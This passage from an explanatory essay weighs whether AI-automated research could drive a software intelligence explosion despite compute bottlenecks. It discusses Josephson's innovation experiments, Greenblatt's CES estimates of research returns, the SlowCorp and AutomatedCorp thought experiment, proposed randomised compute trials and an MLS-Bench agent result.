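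Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several innovations on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million weights. Three compute-independent ones together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5: layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range), a better way to represent word order, and a faster way to calculate attention. Josephson says that compute-dependent innovations such as the transformer can bring gains of 10 to 50 times or more. He attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to these, and concludes that a software explosion would be harder than it might seem.

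A strong objection to the article, made on LessWrong in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is that an innovation can be most valuable in large models and still be discoverable in small ones. The three largest advances Josephson's team identified were the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory attention needs. All three came from experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, about a ten-millionth of the compute in the largest training runs of 2025.

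The objection also applies to the team's own experiments. Multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent innovation they tested. They measured whether it reduced the model's error, but its purpose is to let a finished model run with fewer resources. The experiments are therefore almost no evidence about whether small tests can reveal large gains. Gundlach's results also count against the classification, because the transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny experiments.

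Researchers can sometimes predict the results of a huge training run quite accurately from much smaller ones. One commenter noted that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Another replied that OpenAI presumably ran small tests before GPT-4.5 too, yet GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. According to a rumour in the same discussion, GPT-4.5 predicted text well but was worse than expected at practical tasks. Small experiments may be a better guide to how well a large model will predict text than to how useful it will be.

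Josephson accepts that companies don't need to test constantly at full size. But he points out that an experiment they now consider small may use hundreds of H100s, far more than most outside researchers can get. The early history of the transformer shows that small experiments can lead to very large gains, but today's remaining ideas may not be as easy to test.

### Dividing progress between people and chips

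Greenblatt tried to work out how much of past progress came from researchers and how much from hardware. Based on his own guesses and some informal polls, he supposed that researchers with a tenth of their present compute would make progress about 2.5 times as slowly. Since log₁₀ 2.5 is about 0.4, this suggests the formula

**research effort = compute^0.4 × labour^0.6**

This is the CES formula with ρ = 0, so adding labour can raise research effort without limit, even if compute is fixed. He estimated that compute had been growing 4-fold a year and research labour 1.6-fold, after allowing for duplicated work. On those estimates, research effort grew by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3-fold a year, and compute accounted for about two thirds of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

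If software became 3.5 times as efficient each year, r was about 1.5 while both compute and labour were growing. With compute fixed, only the labour part remains, and r falls to 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A reader got this figure by correcting a mistake in Greenblatt's first calculation, and Greenblatt accepted the correction. But he thought each doubling of training efficiency might be worth two doublings of labour, which would raise r to about 1.8. He put the chance that software alone could cause an explosion at about 50%.

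The result depends heavily on the exponent for compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, uses 0.67 instead of 0.4. This is the average of two estimates of compute's share of OpenAI's research spending. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which makes compute 59% of the total, and a fuller count of research costs raises the share to about 75%. With an exponent of 0.67, Greenblatt's other figures give an r of only about 0.4 before any allowance for more capable AI. But spending shares measure how useful each input is only if companies divide their budgets well, and a company growing as fast as OpenAI may not.

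### A company with slow researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland, who wrote *Slow corporations*, approached the bottleneck through a thought experiment instead. They imagined three AI companies that use the same total amount of compute but very different amounts of labour:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
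| Quality of staff | Today's median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that hired rapidly | The world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. In one calendar year they do 50 years of thinking but get only one year of computing from their chips.

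Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire progress in a tenth of its time or less. They argue that if losing so much labour would be that damaging, gaining a similar amount should be about as helpful. They therefore expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times.

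This resembles the thought experiment about an AI that raises its intelligence from 100 to 1,000, because both change one input and keep the hardware fixed. Here the input is research labour, although its number, speed and quality all change at once. Greenblatt and Lifland also consider reducing the labour before they consider increasing it, which makes the question easier to judge. People in the field have some idea of what a company would lose if its staff were fewer, slower and less talented, but nobody has experience of a researcher with an intelligence of 1,000.

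The argument assumes that the gain and the loss are roughly symmetrical, which they aren't when the inputs are complements. If we ignore staff quality and allow for the extra duplication in a large workforce, each step in the table multiplies useful labour by about 150. With equal weights and ρ at −0.2, the CES formula gives SlowCorp about 1/22 of NormalCorp's progress, and AutomatedCorp less than 7 times NormalCorp's progress. Someone could therefore agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect only a moderate gain from automation. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this possibility to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times as much would hardly help.

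They don't think AI research is like this. The compute available for it has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, and researchers have remained useful throughout. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people and who wonder whether faster thinking would help. Those aliens might wrongly conclude that they were already close to the limit. We should hesitate to conclude the same about ourselves unless we have a particular reason to think that returns start to fall at exactly the human level.

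This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who expects a very low ceiling, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about experiments. A commenter objected that the bottleneck is near-frontier experiments rather than compute, and that the supply of those experiments has not grown by seven orders of magnitude. Someone replied by suggesting that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and optimise its methods for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a scale at which it could run many realistic tests. That might mean using about three orders of magnitude less training compute, which is equivalent to losing slightly more than four years of algorithmic progress, but very fast research might soon make up the loss.

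Another reader found SlowCorp too strange to judge. It has 625,000 H100s for each researcher but only a week to use them, which is shorter than a normal training run. A company that had always worked this way would have developed very different methods, such as automatic searches through thousands of designs. It would probably still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much. AutomatedCorp, by contrast, would have plenty of time to adapt.

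Greenblatt and Lifland think a 20-fold speed-up would probably bring at least three years of overall AI progress within one year. That would not be an explosion by itself, because whether the pace then rose further would still depend on r.

### Experiments on experiments

A direct test of whether a shortage of compute for experiments slows progress would help more than another model. Some recent models leave the question out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves the other uses of compute in research to later work. In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed three kinds of experiment to test this question.

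- Give different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much software progress they make.
- Develop algorithms in small training runs and check how well they work in large ones.
- Train models with different combinations of old and new data and algorithms, to find out how much progress comes from data.

Randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams would test for the bottleneck most directly. If teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many useful improvements, a shortage of chips would matter less than sceptics expect. The improvements would also have to work in large models, and checking that might take as much compute as a leading company's training run. Ho and Whitfill admit that few organisations could afford it. One reader of their article doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and would rather study what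 prevents AI from doing each part of a researcher's job.

Researchers have already done some of this work on a small scale. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new data closely resembles the third proposal, and Gundlach's comparison of transformers with LSTMs covers part of the second. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ. No trial with randomly assigned compute budgets seems to have been published.

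The closest evidence comes from a test in *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents improve machine-learning methods. Five agents worked on five language-model training tasks, each with a compute budget equal to two full training runs of a 345-million-weight model. The agents decided how to divide the budget among experiments of different sizes. GPT-5.4 used little of its budget and was the only one to improve its result, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much more and did worse. Because the agents chose how much compute to use, the test can't show what a larger or smaller budget would have done. It does suggest that more compute is of little use to a researcher who chooses the wrong experiments, and that most leading models still chose badly in the spring of 2026.
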